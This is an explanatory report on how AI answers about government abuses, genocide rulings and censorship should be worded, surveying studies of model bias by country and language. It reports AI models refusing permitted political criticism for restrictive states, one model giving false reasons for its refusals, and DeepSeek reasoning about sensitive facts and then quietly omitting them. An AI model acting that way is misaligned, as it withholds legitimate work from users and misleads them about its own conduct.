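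Critics think the majority relaxed the test while claiming to keep it. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), Milanovic partly agrees that the Court assessed the evidence more flexibly than before, but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. The judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026), so an AI model can state without hedging that the Court found Myanmar responsible for genocide. If asked whether the Court was right, it should explain the dispute over intent.

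### The case against Israel

South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023, alleging genocide in Gaza. Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026) reports that the court has issued three binding orders meant to protect Palestinians while the case continues, but has not given a final ruling. allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports that South Africa's next filing is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029. On that timetable, no ruling can come before mid-2029.

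In its first order, from January 2024, the Court found it plausible that Palestinians in Gaza have at least some of the rights South Africa was seeking to protect, including protection from genocide. The order therefore gives no probability, even a low one, that Israel committed genocide. Many people misread it as a finding that genocide was plausible, and Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time of the order, later corrected them in a BBC interview.

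In September 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel went further. It concluded, on reasonable grounds, that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza through four kinds of act, including killing and measures intended to prevent births. It said that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. This is the ICJ's test for inferring intent, but the commission applied it to facts established on a lower standard of proof. Navi Pillay, who then chaired the commission, was also The Gambia's appointed judge in the Myanmar case and voted with the majority there, so one person took part in both findings.

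Israel rejected the commission's report as distorted and false, and accused its members of repeating Hamas's claims. Israel says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence after the attacks of October 7, 2023, that Hamas operates among civilians, and that Israeli forces take steps to reduce harm to them. In 2024, the same commission found that Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups had committed war crimes on October 7, which counts against the charge that it simply takes Hamas's side.

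The ICC's proceedings are against individuals and concern different crimes. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. They found reasonable grounds to believe that both were responsible for starvation as a method of warfare and for murder and persecution as crimes against humanity. They did not find enough evidence for extermination, and the prosecutor had not asked for a charge of genocide. Neither man has been tried or convicted.

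Legal experts said in The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) that the Myanmar ruling would help South Africa, because it established that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective. Mann agrees that the ruling strengthens the case in law, but thinks it may also make the Court more cautious. EJIL: Talk! points out that most of Myanmar's victims were already in the military's power, whereas most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting. This difference makes it easier for Israel to argue that a military aim alone explains its conduct.

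As of late 2026, a UN inquiry has found that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, Israel denies it, and the ICJ has yet to decide. A model's answer would be inaccurate if it called the Gaza claim a mere allegation, given the inquiry's finding, or if it treated the Myanmar and Gaza claims as equally established, since only the Myanmar case has a final judgment.

### What a denial is worth

All three governments deny the most serious charge against them. A denial is evidence only if innocent governments issue one noticeably more often than guilty ones do. Suppose that guilty governments deny an accusation in 95% of cases and innocent ones in 99%. From even odds, a denial changes the probability of guilt to:

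0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) = 49%

If a claim was 90% likely to be true before the government denied it, it is still about 90% likely afterwards. An answer can add "the government denies this" because readers may well want to know the government's position, but the denial is no reason to state the claim less confidently.

Opening the prisons is different, because a guilty government has much more to lose by it. With some invented rates, and even odds at the start:

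| What the government does | How often if guilty | How often if innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a denial | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Refuses independent investigators | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Gives them free access | 10% | 50% | 17% |

If the investigators then find nothing, and would miss real abuse only one time in five, the probability of abuse falls further, to about 4%. Refusal to admit investigators is weaker evidence of abuse than it may seem, because innocent governments also turn them away, often citing sovereignty.

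Access counts in a government's favor only if investigators choose where to go and can speak to people in private. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, visited Xinjiang in May 2022 and said the trip was not an investigation. A guilty government could arrange a supervised tour almost as easily as an innocent government could, so such a tour should be treated much like a government's denial of the allegations.

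Records can also support a denial. If police say that a prisoner died of a heart attack, they can release the custody log and camera footage and let a doctor chosen by the family attend the autopsy. Courts' rules take into account that the state holds the evidence. In *Selmouni*, the case about French police violence, the European Court of Human Rights held that if someone enters custody healthy and leaves injured, the state must give a plausible explanation. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), a case about a student's disappearance, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that a state can't use a lack of evidence as a defense if the evidence can't be obtained without the state's cooperation.

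A government's specific claims are still worth checking, even if its general denial carries little weight. Myanmar argued that it did not have to prove an innocent explanation, and legally it did not, according to an analysis at Just Security. The explanation it did offer was that its forces were fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army after attacks on police and army posts. The ICJ accepted that those attacks had happened. It then compared the explanation with what the soldiers did and found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

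## How AI answers vary by country, language and developer

AI models add their own distortions to those in the sources. Their training text covers some countries far better than others and differs between languages, and some developers tune their models under laws that require political censorship. Researchers have tested models for these effects since 2023, but very few have directly asked a model how many people a government killed or whether it tortures prisoners.

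Most studies test whether a model will write criticism of a government, supports a right in principle, or describes sensitive people and events correctly, rather than what it says about government abuses. A result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. In March 2026, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests to write a protest flyer criticising Xi Jinping. When the same testers asked whether to support the Communist Party of China, it answered no and cited political repression and human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet in its reasoning. It raised these abuses without being asked about them, so its refusals to write the flyer are weak evidence that it conceals abuses in China.

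### Refusing to criticise rulers

The Llama results come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. It tested ten models from six developers, using English requests and an Australian internet address. Five of the places in the test, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each request targeted a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or the whole government. The Board sent each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

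Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive states and 14% for the permissive ones. The Board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
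| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board reports the pattern for models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so the averages of 34% and 14% don't describe AI models in general. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive states, with an interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is very wide, presumably because the study covered only ten places, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

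Local law can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. A general tendency to refuse topics that are sensitive in China would fit these results better than refusals based on local law.

The reasons models gave for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and explained that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would wrongly believe that the model treated all political figures alike.

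Other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for instance on whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models refused 41% of these requests for both restrictive states and permissive places. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive states. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in those states, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive places. Much of the difference may therefore reflect concern for the protester's safety rather than approval of the government. But all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

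The Board asked no factual questions, so its results don't show whether models deny or understate abuses in restrictive states, or hedge when describing them. Most models refused to write protest flyers more often than limericks. A flyer is also a call to action, so some refusals may reflect caution about protests more than about criticism. The Board also tested the underlying models directly, with the hosts' optional content filters off and an instruction to follow the user's requests exactly, so people who use a chat app may see more refusals or fewer.

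### Supporting a right in principle

Other studies examine what rights AI models say people should have. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models questions such as "Should Kurds have the right to seek asylum?" It used 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and covered roughly 205 national and stateless groups.

In this measure, an answer hedges if it brings in an opposing view, even one that it plays down or only hints at. This differs from the usual sense of hedging, which is lowering a claim's stated confidence. For example, "Yes, they should have the right to return, though their government cites national security" is a hedge. An answer doesn't hedge if it mentions the opposing view only to reject it, or if it describes how well the law protects the right in practice. Non-affirmation means that the answer never amounts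 to a yes. An answer can hedge and still amount to a yes, or never amount to a yes without hedging.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.4%. These figures make hedging look more common than it was, because each group had 23 chances to receive a hedge. If hedges were spread at random, a model that hedged in 1.5% of its answers would hedge at least once for about 29% of the groups.

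Hedging depended on the group in four of the seven models. The evidence is overwhelming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the results for the other three are barely statistically significant. Javed and colleagues ran many such tests, so some of those three results may be due to chance. Adding "Given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model.

None of the models hedged on the right to be free from torture or slavery. They hedged most on the right to take part in elections. A model can therefore say without hedging that Uyghurs should be free from torture and still give a poor answer about whether Chinese police have tortured them.

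### Refusals and missing allegations

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hard censorship of factual answers, in which the model openly refuses, and soft censorship, in which it answers but leaves out something important. The paper uses the word "censorship" loosely, to include cases in which nobody meant to hide anything.

Hard censorship can appear as an error message, a canned refusal repeated word for word across different questions, or a refusal that the model composes itself. Error messages and canned refusals probably come from a filter placed around the model, while composed refusals more likely come from tuning.

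Soft censorship can leave out either praise or an allegation. An omitted allegation is the more serious problem in an answer about abuses, because a user reading a fluent biography of a general has no sign that allegations of war crimes are missing. To measure omissions, Noels and colleagues used agreement between models as a substitute for knowing what a complete answer would contain. If at least 80% of the models that describe a person mention an accusation, they count it as omitted by the rest. For example, if 14 models describe a person and 12 mention an accusation, the other two have omitted it. If only 11 mention it, that is 79%, and no omission is recorded.

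The method detects models whose answers differ from the rest, so it can't detect an abuse that every model leaves out. If all the models omit a massacre because few sources describe it, there is no agreement to depart from and the score is perfect.

In one study, researchers asked 14 models, mostly from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but some models refused far more often. The Russian model GigaChat refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English, almost always with the same kind of canned text. This pattern suggests a filter meant for a domestic audience. DeepSeek refused 5.8% of requests about people born in China and at most 1.3% of requests about people born in any other region.

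The results for omitted allegations are much less clear. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, refused no requests about people born in China. In English, it left out an agreed accusation of crime for three of the nine who had one, but that is too few cases to show that it protects Chinese officials by omission. It also left out accusations against 28% of the African figures, and its answers were short, so brevity could explain much of this. GPT-4o omitted accusations against 11 of 47 Russian-born figures, and Russian censorship is not a plausible explanation for that.

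Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, come closer to testing accuracy. In 2023 and 2025, they asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions on Chinese politics, asking each one up to 100 times in separate conversations. The topics included protests, dissidents and events that Human Rights Watch had covered.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
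|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | not stated |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

The Chinese and American models differed greatly in how often they refused to answer, but much less in how often they made errors. Two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American ones on errors, and DeepSeek was the exception, with an error rate of 22%. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. Some answers disputed the question, and some avoided it. One described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but didn't mention that it blocks websites. Other answers were made up, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work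 on nuclear weapons.

A made-up answer is worse for the user than a refusal because it doesn't look like censorship. But the cause may not be censorship, since a model that knows little about Liu could produce the same sentence by guessing.

### Official positions in answers about other countries

Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to restrict their models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a company seeking approval has to submit 2,000 test questions. Its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or staying within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company also has to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

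A company can pass such a test by making its model react to sensitive topics whichever country they concern. CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia, looked for signs of this in April 2026. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places, on topics from cuisine to political opposition, and had Claude score each answer for material about China that didn't belong in it.

About a tenth of the answers in English gave substantial space to official Chinese positions, and most of those answers barely dealt with the country in the question. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to China's "community with a shared future for mankind". Kimi failed 69% of the time on questions about how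 a country treats its political opposition, and DeepSeek failed 19% of the time. Questions about food or geography caused no trouble except for Taiwan, where even a question about the national cuisine could prompt a statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

A country's relations with China made no difference, so the models' answers don't seem to have been skewed to protect countries friendly to China. Someone who asks one of these models about torture in Kazakhstan or Mexico may get a useless answer even though the Chinese government has no stake in it.

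The legal explanation is plausible but incomplete. All four companies work under the same rules, yet on the ten worst topics Kimi inserted Chinese positions in 41% of its English answers and Zhipu's GLM-5 in 8%. CEIAS asked each question only once per language. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. Its score doesn't measure accuracy, so an answer full of errors about Estonia would pass if it left China out.

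### The language of the question

When CEIAS repeated its questions in Mandarin, the share of answers with inserted Chinese positions on those ten topics rose from 24% to 59%. GLM-5's share rose from 8% to 62%, while the share for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14%.

Language also changes the answers of American models, which Chinese rules don't cover. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested two American and two Chinese models on 60 political issues taken from American and Chinese news. Each model received 18,000 requests in English and 18,000 in Chinese for short texts, such as a letter or a report outline on the treatment of Uyghurs. Another model judged whether each text was for or against the policy or event. The table gives the results for issues concerning China. It combines texts rated "mostly for" with those rated "only for", and does the same for texts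 rated against.

| Model | Against, English | Against, Chinese | For, English | For, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 18% | 11% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3 | 40% | 33% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen-3 | 27% | 11% | 13% | 39% |

In English, DeepSeek wrote against these policies and events as often as GPT-4o-mini did. Their slant also shifted by a similar amount when the language changed. Across all 60 issues, language had a somewhat larger effect than the developer's country, though the developer mattered more for many American issues. The tests measure a text's slant, not its accuracy. For example, a favourable letter about Xinjiang might contain only true statements but leave out the camps.

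The attitudes and principles that models express shift in similar ways. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about the leaders of 197 states, and the models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and had another model score their approval from 1 to 5. Approval was highest in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Chinese censorship can't explain the Hindi result, but translation, less training text or different habits of phrasing might.

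In the study that comes closest to asking about victims, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes in the Israeli-Palestinian and Turkish-Kurdish conflicts. The model gave numbers about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5 several times, so the figure can't be applied to current models. The design is still right for this purpose, because an airstrike has the same death toll in every language, and any difference between the answers must come from the model.

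### Open countries and thin sources

Monitors cover open countries more fully, and a model trained on their reports could reproduce that imbalance. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models’ Underestimation of Press Freedom*. In early 2025, they had six models answer the 117 questions behind the World Press Freedom Index for each of 180 countries. They compared the resulting scores with the index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles from expert answers.

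All six models tended to rate press freedom lower than experts did. DeepSeek scored 71% of countries below the experts' level, and ChatGPT 97%. The shortfall was largest for the freest countries, growing by about 2.5 points for every extra 10 points of press freedom on the 100-point index.

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that models rate free countries too low because journalists there can fill the training text with criticism of their own governments, which censored journalists can't do. They didn't test this, and there is another possible explanation. A model that knows little and gives middling answers about every country would also rate free countries too low. It would tend to rate repressive countries too high, but this could be hidden if the model were also too harsh on countries in general. Either way, the models understated the difference between free and repressive countries, which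 is a serious fault when comparing which country is worse.

Five of the six models also favoured their developer's home country. Most were only less harsh on it than on other countries, but DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points higher than the experts did. Gemini and ChatGPT favoured the United States, so this bias isn't confined to models from authoritarian states. These results cover press freedom, and nobody has shown that the same numbers would hold for torture and killing.

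An expert review gives a better idea of how thin sources affect an answer's wording. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Media and Journalism Research Center, reports how specialists scored eight free chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries during 2025. The specialists rated neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone from 1 to 5.

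The chatbots did well on the persecution of gay and transgender people in Egypt, which human rights groups have documented for decades. Several described police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. On West Papua, where much of the evidence is in local and specialist reporting, they tended to write of "long-standing tensions" and left out much of what Indonesian security forces are alleged to have done. Egypt is not an open country, so the quality of the answers here depends more on how much documentation exists and how easy it is to find than on how free the country is.

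Chatbots also described institutions better than coercion. They explained Saudi Arabia's formal system of government competently but were more cautious about how the state uses force. When describing Egypt's elections, some were vague about the imprisonment of challengers.

One weakness of the review is that its scale can reward the evasiveness it found. An evasive answer that uses a word like "tensions" can score well for neutral wording and restrained tone, and lose marks only for accuracy and balance. That may partly explain why the chatbots' average scores were fairly high, mostly near 4 out of 5.

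### What live search adds

Web search could fill gaps like the one on West Papua by finding local reports that the training data barely covered. It could also add distortions, since a search in the language of a censored country will tend to return what the censors have left. It is unknown which happens more often. Most of the studies above queried models through an API, which normally involves no search.

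The expert review used public chatbots, including Perplexity, which is built around web search. Perplexity scored 4.03 overall, compared with 4.10 for ChatGPT and 4.35 for Gemini. Its lower score isn't evidence that search makes answers worse, because the other chatbots may have searched too. Measuring the effect of search would require asking one model the same questions with search on and off, and saving the pages it found.

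### Censorship, thin sources or caution

An AI could give the same evasive answer about an abuse because of deliberate censorship, a lack of information, or a developer's wish to avoid accusing living people of crimes.

Pan and Xu made the most systematic attempt to separate censorship from other explanations. They found that switching between Chinese and English changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching between a Chinese and an American model. If missing information in Chinese text were the main cause, language should have mattered more. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the 2023 rules, refused least.

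These results make censorship the most likely main cause of the refusals, but none of them is decisive. ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. The researchers confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that information on it was available on Baidu's censored search engine. Those topics are therefore both safer to discuss and better covered in Chinese text, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

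Stronger evidence comes from cases in which a model has the information but leaves it out of its answer. CEIAS describes a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts that appeared in the reasoning were missing or changed in the answer. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports that DeepSeek, when asked to rate Xi, routinely reasoned about avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Xinjiang and didn't mention this to the user. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives, but if a fact appears there, missing information can't explain why the answer omits it.

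Caution about living people can explain only part of this variation. Under a uniform rule against criticising living leaders, Claude would have refused to write flyers about Trump as well as Xi. Such caution also can't explain evasive answers about internet censorship, where no particular person is accused. Models may still be more careful with named people than with institutions. The Oversight Board could check this because it asked about both "the King" and the king by name, but it hasn't yet compared the answers.

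Some designs would separate the explanations more cleanly:

| Comparison | If the cause is censorship | If it is thin sources | If it is caution about living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, with the evidence pasted in | Answer stays evasive | Answer improves | Stays evasive if it names someone living |
| Dead and living officials with similar, well-documented records | Little difference | Little difference | More evasive about the living |
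| Same model before and after tuning | Evasion appears after tuning | Evasion is there from the start | Evasion appears after tuning |
| Same abuse, with only the country's name changed | Depends on the country or topic | Depends on how well the country is documented | No difference |

The last comparison is the weakest because changing the country's name also changes the information the model can draw on. Including the evidence in the prompt avoids that problem. If a model is given the same two pages of prison findings for each of two countries and still writes "tortured" for one and "faces allegations" for the other, a shortage of sources can't explain the difference.

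## Rules for wording an answer

Two leading developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both documents forbid evasive answers. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that the current edition dates from October 29, 2026 and organises its guidance around five values. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about a model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The more detailed wording of October 2025 is therefore still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though particular sentences may have changed.

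In that edition, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. It described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda. For example, a good answer to a question about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of them. A refusal breaks the rules, and so does a pleasant description of the square's monuments and national celebrations. The facts in an answer should also stay the same however the user phrases the question.

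The October 2025 edition ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Models should normally express doubt in everyday words such as "I think", and avoid percentages unless someone asks. They should give uncertain numbers as round figures or ranges.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, and counts them as a breach of honesty. Claude should also never create a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. "There are no reports of torture" would create a false impression if no monitor could enter the prisons. Under the constitution, Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even where this conflicts with the position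 of a government body. On politically sensitive topics, Claude should be accurate, use neutral terms, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also avoid excessive caveats.

### Where the developers' rules stop

These principles are sensible but don't settle how to word a claim of abuse. Neither document explains when a government's denial counts as a perspective that deserves space. What is accepted can also differ from what the evidence supports, as when governments voted not to debate the UN's findings on Xinjiang.

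Neutral wording is also difficult because the loaded word "torture" is sometimes the accurate one. "Enhanced interrogation" sounds more neutral, but the CIA used the term for methods that included near-drowning.

Fairness in these documents mostly concerns political opinions. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, which suits a debate between parties before an election. But whether a government tortured people is a question of fact, and the evidence against one government may be much stronger than the evidence against another. Equal treatment then requires different wording for each.

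Some questions also contain false or unsupported premises. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle them, according to its *Model Release Notes*. "Why does Denmark torture its prisoners?" contains such a premise, but a model that only rejected it would omit the documented rise in prolonged solitary confinement there.

OpenAI's ranking of answers leaves one more choice open, because it gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose a confident right answer earns 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. For a claim with probability p of being true, the expected scores are:

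plain statement = 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

hedged statement = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The plain statement scores better once p is above 75%. If a confident error loses 9 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 89%. Reasonable people could choose either penalty. But a developer who used the lower penalty for errors about one government and the higher penalty for errors about another would get a biased model. Given claims that are 80% likely to be true, it would state those about the first government plainly and hedge those about the second.

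### Nine rules

The following rules apply the findings of human rights measurement to single sentences. Countries A and B are invented.

| Rule | Instead of | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Give each kind of claim its own confidence | "Police may have tortured detainees." | "Police tortured at least three detainees. Whether commanders ordered it is unknown." |
| Hedge by evidence, never by alliance or regime type | "A tortures prisoners. B faces allegations." | "Inspectors documented torture in both countries' prisons." |
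| Say how visible the country is | "There are no reports of torture." | "There are no reports of torture, but no monitor has entered the prisons since 2019." |
| Don't rank countries or years by raw counts | "A is worse, with 600 cases to B's 250." | "Monitors recorded 600 cases in A and 250 in B, but B keeps them out of its prisons, so the counts don't show which is worse." |
| Give ranges with their inclusion rules | "Between 28 and 6,739 civilians died in Mexico in 2021." | "ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021. UCDP counted 28, because it classed hardly any of the dead as civilians." |
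| Count independent sources, not repetitions | "Twenty outlets confirm the massacre." | "One doctor described the massacre, and twenty outlets repeated the account." |
| Attribute legal labels to a body and its standard of proof | "The UN convicted Israel of genocide." | "A UN inquiry concluded in 2025, on reasonable grounds, that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel denies it, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled." |
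| Date the source and note known changes in it | "The State Department finds no significant abuses in Hungary." | "The State Department's report on 2024, an edition it had cut heavily, mentions no credible reports of significant abuses in Hungary." |
| Keep the substance the same in every language | "Police killed 12 protesters" in English, "clashes led to deaths" in Arabic | "Police killed 12 protesters" in both |

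A hedge should go next to the uncertain part of a sentence, because a hedge at the front weakens everything after it. If only the minister's orders are in doubt, the wording "may have tortured detainees on the minister's orders" casts doubt on the torture too.

The rule against hedging by regime type needs a qualification, because a government's past conduct, unlike its alliance with Washington or Beijing, is some evidence of whether a new claim is true, even before anyone investigates. Suppose the starting probability of torture is 20% in one country and 80% in another, and investigators then find evidence that is 50 times likelier if torture occurred than if it didn't. The probabilities rise to about 93% and 99.5%, which justifies confident wording for both claims. If the evidence is only twice as likely under torture, they rise to about 33% and 89%, which justifies different wording for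 each. A country's record can therefore affect the wording when direct evidence is thin, but should hardly affect it when that evidence is strong.

When an AI describes how visible abuses are, it should state who was able to look for them and whether they publish what they find. The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners in many countries but normally reports only to the authorities, so the lack of a public report after a visit is not evidence that prisoners were treated well. Comparisons between years also need care. It is safer to compare countries with similar access in the same year.

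An answer should choose the definition that fits the question and state it. It should not treat two numbers based on different definitions, such as ACLED's and UCDP's for Mexico, as the ends of a range. It should also make clear whether a number is a documented minimum, a statistical estimate or a guess.

An answer needs to attribute a legal label to the body that applied it, because the same evidence can meet one body's standard of proof but not another's. Describing the conduct before giving the label also helps, since a reader who rejects the label still learns what happened. Once a court with jurisdiction has given a final judgment, an answer can report the court's finding without hedging.

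An answer should make the same claims, give the same numbers and express the same level of confidence in every language. The explanation may differ, because a reader in Cairo needs less background on Egyptian courts than a reader in Oslo does. Because censorship can limit what is published in one language, a model should search in at least one other when the topic is sensitive.

### A scale from "established" to "alleged"

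Models also need consistent words for different strengths of evidence. Five levels are probably as many as most readers can keep apart:

| Wording | Evidence that usually justifies it | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| A plain statement, or "it is established that" | An independent court's finding, an admission against the speaker's own interest, or authenticated official records | Over 95% |
| "It is well documented that" | Two or more careful investigations that used different witnesses or records | 85–95% |
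| "Probably" | One careful investigation, or matching accounts from witnesses who had no contact with each other | 60–85% |
| "X reports, but nobody has confirmed" | One source with a good record, before others have checked | 40–60% |
| "X alleges" | A claim without evidence that others can examine | None implied |

The percentages are a starting proposal that nobody has measured. A model should adjust them for how plausible the claim was beforehand and for serious evidence against it. If the evidence mostly contradicts a claim, the answer should be "probably not", or "false" if investigators have disproved it, as they did the story that Iraqi soldiers took babies out of incubators. "Alleged" has no percentage because it only describes who made the claim. An answer that uses it for a well-documented abuse leaves out what the evidence shows.

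The weight an answer gives a court ruling should also depend on who controls the court. When a government-controlled court convicts a police officer of torture, the conviction is close to an admission by the government, so the answer should state the torture plainly. An acquittal by the same court is little better as evidence than a government denial.

Two older scales show what a wording scale can and can't do. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) on analytic standards, whose current version dates from 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used guidance from 2010 for its fifth and sixth assessments.

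| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (ICD 203) or virtually certain (IPCC) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203) or about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (ICD 203) or exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

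An intelligence analyst would call a claim with a 60% probability "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". When a model is trained on reports from both fields, its training data therefore contains the same words with different meanings.

Both organisations separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence. The IPCC rates its confidence from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The five-level scale above is simpler because it merges them, but it loses information. A claim with an 80% probability would get "probably" whether it rested on one excellent investigation or ten weak ones. An answer can include the missing information by naming the evidence, as in "probably,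 based on one investigation with access to hospital records".

Readers don't reliably understand words about probability the way the writer meant them. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65%, but colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

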